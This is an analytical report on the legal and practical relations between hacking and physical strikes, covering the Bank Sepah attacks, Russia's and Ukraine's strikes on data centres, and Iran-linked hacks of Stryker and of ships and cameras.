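| If in doubt, presume that an object is civilian | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| Verify the target and choose the least harmful means | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| Call off the attack if civilian harm would be excessive | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
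| Take constant care to spare civilians | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Do not destroy enemy property unless war imperatively demands it | Applies | Disputed | Probably applies |

The rule on enemy property in the Hague Regulations of 1907 applies whether or not an operation counts as an attack. It could fill part of the gap, but lawyers disagree about whether digital records are "property" under a text that old.

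Under the narrow reading, the rules on missiles protect the records only because they are stored on physical equipment. If the building were a lawful target, a commander taking this view would have to weigh the lives of the night staff but not the loss of a million people's savings records, unless that loss would foreseeably injure someone.

Some data has separate legal protection. *Twenty years on*, an article on cyber operations and the protection of civilians, discusses special rules for medical facilities and humanitarian organisations, as well as the rules for operations that fall short of an attack. A hospital's patient records therefore have a better claim to protection from deletion than a bank's accounts, even on a narrow reading of the law.

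### Whether Bank Sepah was a lawful target

The best argument that the bank was a military objective is that it handled the military payroll. A payroll system serves the armed forces directly, while an oil terminal's exports only fund them. The payroll system was also hard to replace, because the government could not simply pay its soldiers in cash. Miad Maleki, a former US Treasury official quoted by Fortune, said that Iranian banks were running out of banknotes every day in January 2026 and informally capped withdrawals at $18 to $30 a day.

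An air-defence crew that is paid late can still fire its missiles. To meet the legal test, the attacker would have to expect a definite military advantage from the delay. Geopolitical Monitor suggests that the United States and Israel may have hoped to encourage defections from the security forces and new protests. Defections would weaken Iran's armed forces, but whether unpaid soldiers would leave is speculative. Protests would be a political gain, which Schmitt does not accept as a military advantage.

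Geopolitical Monitor also notes that Israel listed Iran's central bank as a terrorist organisation after the 2025 war, and argues that this prepared the way for strikes on banks under its control. Neither that listing nor the IRGC's lists of American companies can make a building a military objective. The United States or Israel has an arguable case if the missile hit servers that were processing the armed forces' pay that morning, but a poor one if it hit a branch or an office. Because cash was short, civilians also had few other ways to pay if cards stopped working, which could matter for proportionality.

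Much of this argument may not apply to the hack. If Israel was behind it, Israel's own reading of the law would not have required the hackers to show that the bank was a military objective, as long as they expected no injury or physical damage. Whoever fired the missile did have to show that the bank was a military objective.

### When a state may answer hacking with bombs

The word "attack" also appears in the separate body of law on when a state may resort to force. Schmitt's *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law* distinguishes the two meanings. In the law of armed conflict, an "attack" is a kind of military operation, to which the targeting rules apply. An "armed attack" under Article 51 of the UN Charter entitles the victim to use force in self-defence. Article 2(4) of the Charter uses a third term, prohibiting the "use of force".

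In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. A state can therefore suffer an illegal use of force without gaining the right to bomb in return. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force.

The *Tallinn Manual* experts applied the same test to hacking, by comparing the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a physical one. In peacetime, a state whose largest bank suffers a hack by another state might face any of these situations:

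- Online banking fails for a day. Few governments would call this a use of force. The victim can impose sanctions or expel diplomats. It can also take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts short of force, such as disabling the servers that the hackers used.
- The hackers wipe both of the bank's data centres, and payments fail across the country for weeks. The Netherlands said in 2019 that it could not rule out treating an operation with very serious financial effects as a use of force. France said that considerable economic damage could even amount to an armed attack. Many other governments would want to see physical harm.
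- The hackers move on from the bank to the power grid and cause explosions that kill hundreds of people. Almost any government would call this an armed attack.

Even after an armed attack, the victim may use only the force it needs to stop the attack or prevent its continuation, and may not use force simply to punish. The response need not be of the same kind as the attack, so a victim could lawfully bomb the hackers' building, but only if nothing milder, such as cutting off their network access, would stop them from killing more people.

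Iran's right to self-defence in June 2025 did not depend on the hack, because Israel had already been bombing it for four days. The best-known case of a state bombing hackers in response to a cyber attack also took place during a conflict. In May 2019, during an exchange of fire with Hamas, Israel's army said it had stopped an attempted cyber attack and then bombed the building in Gaza where the hackers worked. In peacetime, states have been more restrained. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 after blaming it for a destructive hack of Albanian government systems.

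### American and NATO policy

The White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) on 6 March 2026, a week into the war with Iran. It states, "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm." Hammond-Errey (2026), writing for Australia's Lowy Institute, says many readers take this to mean that the United States will now consider every kind of response to hacking. TechRadar's *American power will finally stand up in cyberspace* says it is unclear whether the line refers to military force or to measures such as sanctions.

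The text supports the more cautious reading. The specific threats that follow are to dismantle networks, pursue hackers and spies, and impose sanctions on foreign hacking companies. The White House also promises to use "all instruments of national power", which normally include armed force, to make the consequences of aggression more severe. But the strategy does not say how serious a hack must be before the United States would bomb anyone, or what proof of responsibility it would need. It does not mention the UN Charter or self-defence under international law.

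The threat is not new, since the Obama administration reserved the right in 2011 to answer hostile acts in cyberspace by military means. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six policy areas mirrors earlier government policy. The strategy therefore does not show that the United States has lowered its threshold for a military response. The Sepah strike five days later does not show this either, because nobody has described it as a reply to hacking.

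NATO's members have said since 2014 that a cyber attack could lead them to invoke Article 5 of their treaty, which treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. In their 2021 summit communiqué, quoted in Digital Watch's *Cyberattacks now can invoke Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty*, they said that they would decide case by case and that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in some circumstances amount to an armed attack. Defense One (2021) considered the word "cumulative" the most important change. Under this wording, a dozen hacks could together justify a response that none would justify alone. The passage does not explain how to add them up or how close together they must be.

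The allies have not specified these details since. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), issued on 8 July, reaffirms Article 5 without setting any threshold for cyber attacks. Five days later, NATO (2026) condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" against its members and partners. Invoking Article 5 would not automatically mean war, since each ally decides for itself what action is necessary.

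Keeping the threshold vague means an adversary cannot safely work just below it, but the adversary may also misjudge where it lies. A government that has repeatedly wiped bank data without facing a military response has some reason to think it can do so again.

### Attribution and escalation

To claim self-defence against a state because of a hack, the victim normally has to show that the state was responsible for it. The hack of Bank Sepah was Israel's act if Predatory Sparrow acts on Israel's instructions or under its control, but not if the group consists of volunteers whose work Israel merely welcomes. More than a year later, outsiders have not established which is true and still refer to "links" between the group and Israel. The missile was easier to attribute, since only two countries were bombing Tehran at the time and Iran was at war with both.

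Victims may not know whether anyone attacked them. On 13 June 2026, services failed at four Iranian banks: Melli, Tejarat, Saderat and the Export Development Bank. Officials called it a "limited" cyber attack the next day, according to Xinhua's *"Limited" cyberattack disrupts 4 Iranian banks' services* (2026). By the sixth day they were blaming a technical fault, according to IntelliNews' *Iran's four major banks face sixth day of service hacks* (2026). They may have changed their account because the hack embarrassed them, or because they were wrong at first. If Iran had retaliated with missiles on the first day, it might have been responding to a technical fault.

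A physical response can also spread the conflict to places the hack never reached. Within hours of the Sepah strike, Iran's military command said it was now free to target banks linked to the United States and Israel across the region, and told people to stay a kilometre away from them. HSBC closed its branches in Qatar, and Citi told staff to leave its Dubai offices. Iran had threatened bank buildings, but American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* (2026) warned American banks to expect hacking as well. Pro-Iranian groups had already claimed attacks on the websites of Riyadh Bank and the Bank of Jordan.

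Bombing can also make hackers harder to control. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that Iran's internet connectivity had fallen to 1–4% of normal after the war began, according to American Banker. Unit 42 expected this to hinder sophisticated attacks by state hackers, but warned that some hacking units might be operating in isolation and could depart from their usual patterns. A unit that has lost contact with its commanders may attack a bank they would have left alone, and may not receive an order to stop.

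## Russia and Ukraine: attacks on networks and data centres since 2022

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both countries have attacked each other's digital services with hacking, missiles and drones. Hacking caused the best-known outages in the early years. In September 2026 Russia began bombing Ukrainian data centres in quick succession, and in October Ukraine started bombing Russian ones. The war has lasted long enough to compare how hacking and bombing affected similar targets and how long the victims took to recover.

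### The Viasat hack, February 2022

On 24 February 2022, the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite network that the American company Viasat uses to supply broadband across Europe. The European Union later said the attack began about an hour before the invasion. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

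The hackers got in through a misconfigured VPN, which gives staff remote access to a private network. According to iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack*, they reached the network Viasat uses to manage its customers' modems and sent legitimate management commands that overwrote the modems' memory. A factory update could repair a modem, but Viasat and its supplier Skylogic found it quicker to send replacements. They had shipped nearly 30,000 about five weeks after the attack.

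In Germany, the turbine maker Enercon could no longer monitor or reset about 5,800 wind turbines remotely, though they kept generating power on automatic control. The effect on Ukraine's army is less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber-security official, first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the army's satellite links were a backup for its land lines.

Governments can take much longer to attribute a cyberattack than a missile attack, where victims can usually tell within hours who was responsible. Britain, the United States and the European Union formally blamed Russia for the Viasat hack on 10 May 2022, 75 days after it happened, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. Russia denies carrying out any offensive cyber operations.

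The hack also poses a problem for lawyers who, like most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts, ask whether a repair needs new physical parts. The modems needed only new software, but Viasat replaced thousands of them. It would be odd if the hack's legal status depended on how the company chose to repair the damage.

### Moving the state's data out of the country

Until 2022 Ukrainian law kept most government data on the state's own servers inside the country. On 17 February, a week before the invasion, parliament voted to let state bodies use commercial clouds. On 12 March the government allowed them to keep data abroad while martial law lasted.

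Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in June 2022 that Russia had hit a Ukrainian government data centre in an early cruise missile attack. He did not give the location or describe the damage, so his account gives little basis for judging what the state would have lost without copies elsewhere. According to Smith, ministries moved many of their most important systems to the cloud within ten weeks. Microsoft supplied the technology free and valued it at $107 million.

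Amazon sent storage devices about the size of a suitcase. Sending one petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a one-gigabit-per-second line would take about 93 days of continuous transfer. The same data fits on 13 80-terabyte devices, which a van can carry to Poland. According to Amazon, PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, moved about four petabytes of data and 270 applications to Amazon's cloud in less than 45 days. Sending that much data over the one-gigabit line would have taken about a year.

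### Kyivstar and OwenCloud

On 12 December 2023 hackers crippled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cyber security at Ukraine's security service, the SBU, told Reuters that the hackers had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers and destroyed the core of the network. Subscribers' phones could not simply switch to another operator's masts, because that operator must first verify the subscriber with the home network, and Kyivstar's network could not respond.

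Air-raid alerts failed in some places, and some card terminals and cash machines stopped working. Kyivstar began restoring calls the next day and had all its services back by 20 December. Its parent company, VEON, expected the compensation it offered customers to reduce its 2024 revenue by about $95 million.

Vitiuk blamed Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, and said the hackers had been inside the network since at least May. He said the hack had little effect on military communications. After seven months of preparation, the disruption lasted about eight days and mostly affected civilians. The masts, cables and buildings were intact, so engineers could reload the software without first waiting for builders or new power equipment, unlike Amazon's engineers in the Gulf.

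Ukrainian hackers have also erased data on a large scale. In April 2024 Ukrainian media quoted an SBU source as saying that hackers had destroyed OwenCloud, a Russian service that companies use to monitor industrial equipment. The source claimed that more than 10,000 organisations used it, including arms makers and energy companies, and that the hackers had erased 300 terabytes of data from 400 virtual and 42 physical servers. These figures come from the attackers' side and, even if correct, do not show how much data the owner later recovered from backups.

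### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres in 2026

Russian forces have intensified their strikes on data centres and telecoms sites since mid-September 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank (summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*). From 23 to 25 September, the strikes damaged sites or equipment of at least seven providers. Many of the targets were in ordinary office buildings. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes further strikes on offices in Kyiv and Dnipro on 28 September, although officials did not say which companies were inside.

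The companies confirmed much of the damage. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* lists ten earlier hits, one of which damaged Kyivstar's head office. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* cites President Zelenskyy for the casualties. Russia's Defence Ministry is the only source for some later strikes, and its claims appear in Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026) and Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026).

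| Date in 2026 | Target | Reported damage | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Kyiv data centres used by the internet providers UTELS and Pavutyna | Internet disruption for about 100,000 households | Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry |
| 24 September | CityHost.UA's equipment and a data centre used by MiroHost | Damage to the first, destruction of the second | The New Voice of Ukraine |
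| 25 September | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage, but services continued from backup sites | Datagroup |
| 25 or 26 September | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown, with several television channels off the air | Meduza; Cosmonova confirms the strike |
| 27 September | A data centre in Kyiv, hit twice | Three people injured, two of them children | President Zelenskyy |
| 6 October (announced) | The Parkovyi, Ukrtelecom, Giga and Podolskyi data centres | No details | Russia's Defence Ministry alone |
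| 11 October | Data centres not named in the announcement | No details | Russia's Defence Ministry alone |
| 19 October | A Datagroup data centre | Damage beyond repair by a ballistic missile, but services continued from backup sites | Datagroup |

Russia says openly that it is targeting data centres. On 26 September the Defence Ministry said the centres "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". The next day it posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!". Xinhua reports that the ministry cited military logistics and troop control as reasons for the strikes it announced on 6 October.

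Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a parliamentary subcommittee on cyber security, says Ukraine's authorities have seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government networks. He has a reason to deny it, but the visible effects were on households, web hosts and television, and the ministry has published little to show that a particular building had a military use. ISW thinks Russia mainly wants to hurt Ukraine's economy because its ground offensives have failed. MiroHost's founder, Oleksandr Olshanskyi, thinks Russia wants to disrupt business and spread panic. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, says it wants to cut the networks that carry air-raid alerts. If he is right, the strikes could cause deaths well away from the data centres.

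Ukraine's internet has stayed up partly because it has thousands of providers. A strike can cut off one provider's customers, and the loss of a traffic exchange in Kyiv also affected customers in the Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi regions. But Russia could not disconnect all of Ukraine by destroying a small number of buildings. The Institute for the Study of War expects the strikes to raise prices, since providers have to repair and replace equipment.

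### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

Ukraine called its own strikes a response to the Russian ones, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). On the night of 8 October its drones hit Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) reports that they struck a machine-tool plant whose premises also house a Yandex data centre. A machine-tool plant can be a military target, so this strike alone would not prove that Ukraine was targeting the servers, but the next two strikes make that much more likely.

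On 9 October drones hit Yandex's data centre in Kaluga. Fire Point, which makes the drones, announced the strike and called the site Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) reports Yandex's confirmation that the strike had disabled several modules. On 11 October a strike shut down a third Yandex site, in the Vladimir region. Ukraine then hit a data centre and AI hub of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in Balakovo on 14 October, and a data centre serving the social network VKontakte in St Petersburg on 18 October. All three companies have revealed little about the damage, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'*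 (2026).

Yandex had prepared to lose one data centre. It regularly ran drills in which it shut one of its six sites and moved the work to the others. After the first strike this partly worked, as Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, reports. Yandex moved its work elsewhere but warned customers that they might not be able to start new servers, and its network connectivity fell to about 70% of normal. (Antoniuk counts five Yandex data centres, not six.)

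The later strikes did much more harm because the earlier ones had already used up spare capacity. For example, a company with six equal data centres, each running at 80% of capacity, can lose one and move its work to the other five, which would then run at 96%. If it loses two, the remaining four can handle only 83% of the work, even at full capacity. If it loses three, that falls to 63%. To survive the loss of three sites without cutting service, the company would have to keep half of every site idle, which is expensive. Yandex's position was a little better, because the Kaluga site lost only some of its modules. Still, after the third strike Yandex switched its cloud to emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, took this to mean that the company had no spare capacity left.

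Many companies had built their services on Yandex, so the strikes also disrupted banks, shops and news sites. Russia's arbitration courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings. Some people could not access money they kept in Yandex Pay, and one wrote: "All my money's on Yandex, so I have no money for food."

The effects also crossed borders. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food through Yandex, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems. The Yandex strikes, like the Viasat hack, disrupted the services that depended on the target wherever people used them. Bombs can therefore cause outages far from where they land, as software faults can, although the Gulf strikes had seemed to suggest that the outages they cause are local.

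A month later, Yandex reported that it had restored about 97% of the data affected by the strikes but had permanently lost the other 3%, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Yandex blamed the loss on badly damaged equipment and on customers who had no external backups, and said that customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing. In Amazon's Bahrain region, by contrast, even copies in several zones had not been enough.

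The hardware may take much longer to replace. On the day of the Sasovo fire, Yandex said it could not confirm whether the equipment there was repairable, according to the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). The sites hit in October held three supercomputers on which Yandex trains AI models. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet-freedom activist, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia far behind in AI. He may be right, but in mid-October it was still uncertain whether the machines had survived. On 29 October, Yandex withdrew its financial forecast for the year, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026).

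Neither government has made a strong public legal case for its strikes. Russia at least claims that the buildings it hits have a military use, but gives little evidence for any one of them. Ukraine calls its strikes a response, but this does not help its legal case because both countries, unlike Iran, are parties to Additional Protocol I, which bans reprisals against civilian objects.

### Why keeping data abroad worked for Ukraine

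The Associated Press credits Ukraine's storage of critical data in allied European countries with limiting the damage from Russian strikes. Russia's policy of keeping data within its borders has made it far more vulnerable. The AP's explanation is probably right about government data, but it does not account for everything that survived in the autumn. Datagroup and Cosmonova kept customers' data safe at backup sites whose locations they did not disclose publicly, and some or all of these sites may have been in Ukraine. Spreading copies widely can help even if they all stay in the country.

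Moving the data took time, and Ukraine had some warning. American officials had been predicting an invasion for months when parliament changed the law. A ministry that starts copying its files after the first missile strike may not finish before the next one. In the UAE, Amazon's customers had about 17 hours between the failures of the first and second zones.

Ukraine also needed working connections to servers abroad. The cables to its western neighbours stayed in use, and people in Ukraine could usually reach those servers through one of the country's many internet providers. Storing data abroad protects it but doesn't keep those connections working. During the Kyivstar outage, a subscriber with no other connection could not have opened a government app even if its servers in Europe were working.

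The third condition was that foreign companies were willing to help. Microsoft and Amazon both helped, and Microsoft did so for free. A government on worse terms with the United States could not count on such help. A supplier can also withdraw free services, just as Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's defence ministry.

Russia has not bombed the countries that store Ukraine's data. Most of Ukraine's European allies belong to NATO, so a missile aimed at one of their data centres could start a much larger war. Customers in the UAE could not safely move their data to nearby Bahrain, because Iran was attacking it too. Yandex advised its customers to arrange backup capacity with three Russian competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud. Within a week, Ukraine had hit the VKontakte data centre, which belongs to the same group as VK Cloud. Backing up with another Russian company spreads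 the risk but leaves all the copies within range of the same drones. VK Cloud also has two zones in Kazakhstan, where Yandex has had servers since 2024, but Russia's rules limit how much its companies can use sites abroad.

Storing data abroad protects much less against hackers than against physical attacks. In December 2024, hackers disabled the registers in which Ukraine's Justice Ministry records property, companies and marriages. A pro-Russian group claimed to have deleted backups in Poland as well. The ministry restored the registers over the following weeks, so it must still have had usable copies somewhere. A disconnected copy in a country at peace protects against both dangers, but it is always slightly out of date.

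### Whether Russia coordinated its hacking and bombing

In April 2022 Microsoft reported that Russia's hacking was strongly correlated with its military operations, and sometimes timed to match them. Its analysts, who saw many intrusions while defending customers' systems, compared the dates, places and types of target with public reports of fighting. They counted nearly 40 destructive hacks between 23 February and 8 April. In their best-known example, hackers attacked a Ukrainian broadcaster on 1 March, the same day a missile hit Kyiv's television tower. Microsoft said it could not tell whether hackers and soldiers were working together or separately pursuing the same priorities.

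Matches of this kind are easy to find in an intense war. Suppose missiles hit a city on 10 of those 45 days, and hackers who know nothing about the missiles attack offices there on 6 randomly chosen days. The chance that at least one hack falls on a missile day is about 80%. A proper test would have to count hacks with no matching strike, and strikes with no matching hack, as carefully as the matches. Microsoft also sees mainly its own customers' systems, and may see more of some regions and industries than others.

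In 2019 the political scientists Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared more than 1,800 cyber attacks with about 26,000 acts of violence in the conflict in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2016. They found that the hacking had little or no measurable effect on the fighting and proceeded independently of it. Most of the cyber attacks were minor, however, so the result might not apply to more serious ones. In December 2022 Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment reviewed the first months of the full-scale invasion. He concluded that hacking may have helped Russia modestly at the start but had done negligible damage since, and he found little sign that Russia combined it well with conventional force.

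Two cyberattacks show stronger signs of coordination with military operations than the rest. The Viasat hack came about an hour before the invasion and disrupted a network that Ukraine's army used, so its timing and target are hard to explain as a coincidence. On 10 October 2022, Sandworm tripped circuit breakers at a Ukrainian electrical substation while Russia was firing missiles at power plants across the country. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, found that the hackers may have had the tools ready about three weeks earlier and could have been waiting for the right moment. But Mandiant could not show that anyone had ordered them to wait for the missiles. The missiles did far more damage to the power supply than the hackers did.

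Part of the explanation is practical. The Kyivstar hackers needed months inside the network, and the company might have found them during that time. A commander planning a missile strike for tomorrow night can't order a hack of the same building unless hackers are already inside its network. Even then, they may prefer to keep their access for spying. Coordination is therefore easiest at the start of an operation planned well in advance, such as an invasion, and much harder during the daily bombing that follows.

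Some Russian commentators also describe physical strikes as a way to stop hackers. The military analyst Alexei Leonkov said in Sputnik's *Russia’s Methodical Data Center Strikes Wiping Out Ukraine’s Dual-Use Digital Infrastructure* (2026) that Russia was hitting data centres partly to stop Ukrainian cyber operations and online fraud. This is one analyst's opinion, published by Russian state media. According to Meduza, cyber-security experts reported that Russian bot traffic fell to 49% of its usual level after the Yandex strikes. Zelenskyy took this as a sign of fewer fake accounts, but bot traffic can also include harmless programs, such as those that search engines use to read websites. Nobody has shown that Ukraine chose its targets to disrupt Russian online operations.

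Press accounts of the strikes on Datagroup, Cosmonova and Yandex do not describe any hack timed to coincide with them. There is better evidence that Russia hacks and physically attacks the same companies at different times. Hackers wiped Kyivstar's network in December 2023, and a Russian drone damaged its head office nearly three years later.

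## Iran-linked hacking in support of missile strikes and beyond the battlefield

There are few signs that Russia planned its hacking and bombing together in Ukraine. Iran and its allies have used a wider range of combinations. Hacking and physical force can be related in at least four ways, and Iran-linked hackers provide an example of each, though some examples are better documented than others.

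- **Hacking gathers information for a strike.** In January 2024 hackers looked up a ship's position, and days later Houthi forces in Yemen fired a missile at it.
- **Hacking and striking happen at the same time.** In June 2025, according to Israeli officials, Iran watched Jerusalem through hacked cameras while attacking Israel with missiles.
- **One replaces the other.** After American air strikes destroyed reservoirs in Iran, hackers claimed to have broken into water companies in California.
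- **Hacking carries the war to distant civilian firms.** In March 2026 hackers wiped computers at Stryker, an American medical-device company.

The ship and camera cases would require hackers and missile crews to share information, but the hackers could have attacked the American companies without telling the armed forces.

### The ship and the Jerusalem cameras

In November 2025, four months before Iran bombed its data centres, Amazon published research on hacking designed to support physical military operations, for example by helping armed forces choose or hit targets. *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings* calls this "cyber-enabled kinetic targeting". Amazon wanted a new term because "cyber-kinetic operations" usually means hacking that itself causes physical damage, and it considered "hybrid warfare" too broad. Its researchers used decoy systems that attract hackers, data that customers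 had agreed to share, and information from governments and other companies.

The ship case involves Imperial Kitten, a group suspected of working for the IRGC. On 4 December 2021 it broke into a vessel's platform for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which transmits ships' identities and locations. By August 2022 it was targeting other vessels, and in one case it gained access to the onboard security cameras. On 27 January 2024 it searched for the location of a specific ship. On 1 February US Central Command reported that the Houthis, Iran's allies, had fired a missile at that ship. The attack was ineffective.

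The Jerusalem case involves MuddyWater, which the US government ties to a company working for Iran's intelligence ministry. The group set up a server on 13 May 2025 and used it on 17 June to reach a hacked server that carried live video from cameras in Jerusalem. Iran launched widespread missile attacks on the city on 23 June. The same day, Israeli officials said Iran was using hacked cameras to adjust its aim, and they urged people to disconnect theirs.

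### How much the timing proves

Amazon calls the connection between the search and the missile "unmistakable", but it published no evidence that the hackers passed the ship's position to the Houthis. It is also hard to judge whether the timing was a coincidence without knowing how many other ships the hackers looked up.

Suppose any one ship in the area has a 0.3% chance of being attacked in a given five-day period. If the hackers searched for a single ship, a coincidental attack within five days is very unlikely. If they searched for 200 ships over the months, there is about a 45% chance that the Houthis would attack at least one within five days of the search without any help from the hackers. Amazon describes only one search. The hackers and the Houthis may also have noticed the ship for the same reason, such as its owner or cargo.

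The search alone could not have aimed the missile. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers more than 1,400 nautical miles in five days, so the missile crew would have needed a much more recent position. Knowing the ship's route might have helped the Houthis decide to wait for it, but they did not need hackers for that, because most merchant ships broadcast their positions by radio and commercial websites publish them. The link is plausible, since Iran arms the Houthis and the search was so specific, but the dates do not prove it.

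The dates are even weaker evidence in the Jerusalem case. Iran had been firing missiles at Israel since the war began in mid-June, so hackers who opened a camera feed on almost any day would have done so shortly before or after an attack. The statement by Israeli officials strengthens the case, and so does the video's obvious use, which is to show a missile crew in Iran where its missiles land. Amazon does not establish that the officials meant the same cameras MuddyWater had reached, or that any crew changed its aim.

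Amazon's definition also requires intent. If hackers broke into cameras for ordinary spying and an officer later found the video useful for a missile strike, the hack would not qualify, because it was not "specifically designed" for that purpose. CyberScoop quotes Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, as saying that the boundaries between cyber and kinetic operations "are dissolving". Amazon's two cases support only the narrower conclusion that hackers can do some of the work of spies and spotter aircraft. Because both cases are Iranian, they are also weak evidence for Amazon's forecast that many states will do the same.

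Hackers may want access to a company's systems because of what they could observe through them. Amazon advises organisations to consider how an intruder could use their systems to support a physical attack on the organisation itself or on someone else. For example, a data centre's cameras could show an attacker whether the first drone had hit the cooling units.

### Hacking and striking at the same time

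If the Israeli officials were right, the hackers were watching Jerusalem during the same days as the missile attacks, which is the nearest Iranian example of hacking and missile attacks happening at once. But the cameras only supplied information. Nobody has reported that Iran also used hacking to disable air-raid warnings or air defences as the missiles arrived. The hack of the Viasat satellite network at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine remains a clearer example of hackers timing the disruption of a service to coincide with an attack.

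Events on the same day can also be unrelated. On 11 March 2026 a missile hit Bank Sepah's building in Tehran, and Iran-linked hackers attacked Stryker. The hackers said they were retaliating for cyber attacks on Iran and its allies, and nobody has shown that they began work on the attack that morning, so it may not have been an immediate reply to the missile.

### Answering bombs with hacking, and hacking with bombs

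Handala, the group that claimed the Stryker attack, also said that it had broken into Californian water companies. Kanchwala's *Iran-Linked Hackers Claim Breach of California Water Systems* reports that the group presented this as retaliation for American air strikes on reservoirs in Sirik, in southern Iran, which affected 20,000 residents. Handala published screenshots of control dashboards, billing data and login records, but no utility had confirmed the breach.

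InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, describes what is probably the same incident. It reports that in June Handala claimed a data leak at the water supplier Cal Water and said it could have interrupted the water supply. Cal Water found no evidence of activity in its industrial control systems. Hacking gave Iran a way to threaten a place it could not easily bomb, but the hackers' screenshots did far less harm than the air strikes, which destroyed reservoirs.

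States can also respond to hacking with force instead of digital or legal measures. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* reports that Israeli officials claimed air strikes had recently killed several of the Iranian leaders behind Handala. The FBI instead seized web domains, but CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reports that the group's site was working again a day later. Handala was still claiming new victims in June, so neither response stopped it.

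### The attack on Stryker

Stryker, based in Michigan, makes surgical robots, implants and hospital beds. According to The Record, the hackers got into Microsoft Intune, which IT departments use to manage staff computers and phones remotely, and used its wipe function to erase the devices. On 12 March the company said it had found no malware. By 23 March, according to its *Customer Updates* (2026), investigators had found a malicious file that helped the hackers hide their activity but could not spread.

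Handala claimed that it had erased more than 200,000 systems and forced offices in 79 countries to close, according to MassDevice. The Record repeats the number of devices as fact, but Cybersecurity Dive mentions only thousands. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that many Stryker employees went home on the first day because they could not work.

The hack disrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Sales staff took orders by hand, and Britain's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system. Some operations to fit personalised implants in the week of 16 March were rescheduled because the parts were late. Stryker restored electronic ordering and most of its manufacturing by late March. On 9 April, 29 days after the attack, it told investors that its manufacturing network was fully operational. Newmarker (2026), in *Stryker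 results miss after Q1 cyberattack, company sticks with guidance*, reports that first-quarter results fell short of analysts' forecasts and the shares dropped by more than 3%, but that Stryker kept its forecast for the year.

Stryker said throughout that its products were safe and that its system for sending patient data to hospitals was working normally. American prosecutors nevertheless found that the attack had interfered with emergency care in Maryland. Some hospitals had cut their connections to Stryker as a precaution, and clinicians had to rely on radio and verbal descriptions. A hack can disrupt systems that the hackers never touched, because users cannot immediately tell whether those systems are safe.

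The disruption in Maryland also makes it easier to argue that the hack was an unlawful "attack" on civilian objects, even under the narrow view that an attack must foreseeably cause injury or physical damage. But in the passages The Record quotes, prosecutors did not say that anyone was hurt.

Attribution was quick. Handala claimed the attack the same day, though neither Stryker nor any agency had yet confirmed that an Iranian group was responsible. Eight days later, the Justice Department announced that Iran's intelligence ministry ran the website where Handala had made the claim. The FBI had linked the site to three others through shared infrastructure, Iranian IP addresses and common methods. Security researchers already regarded Handala as a cover for a state hacking unit, according to SecurityWeek.

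Those findings link the website to the ministry, and the website claimed the hack. Handala also posted data stolen from the company, so it is unlikely to have taken credit for someone else's work. Cybersecurity Dive points out that the FBI did not name Stryker in its partly redacted affidavit, though the details match. The attribution is firm by the standards of hacking cases, but it comes from a seizure warrant, not a trial where Iran or anyone else could contest the evidence.

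### No known hack of the Gulf data centres

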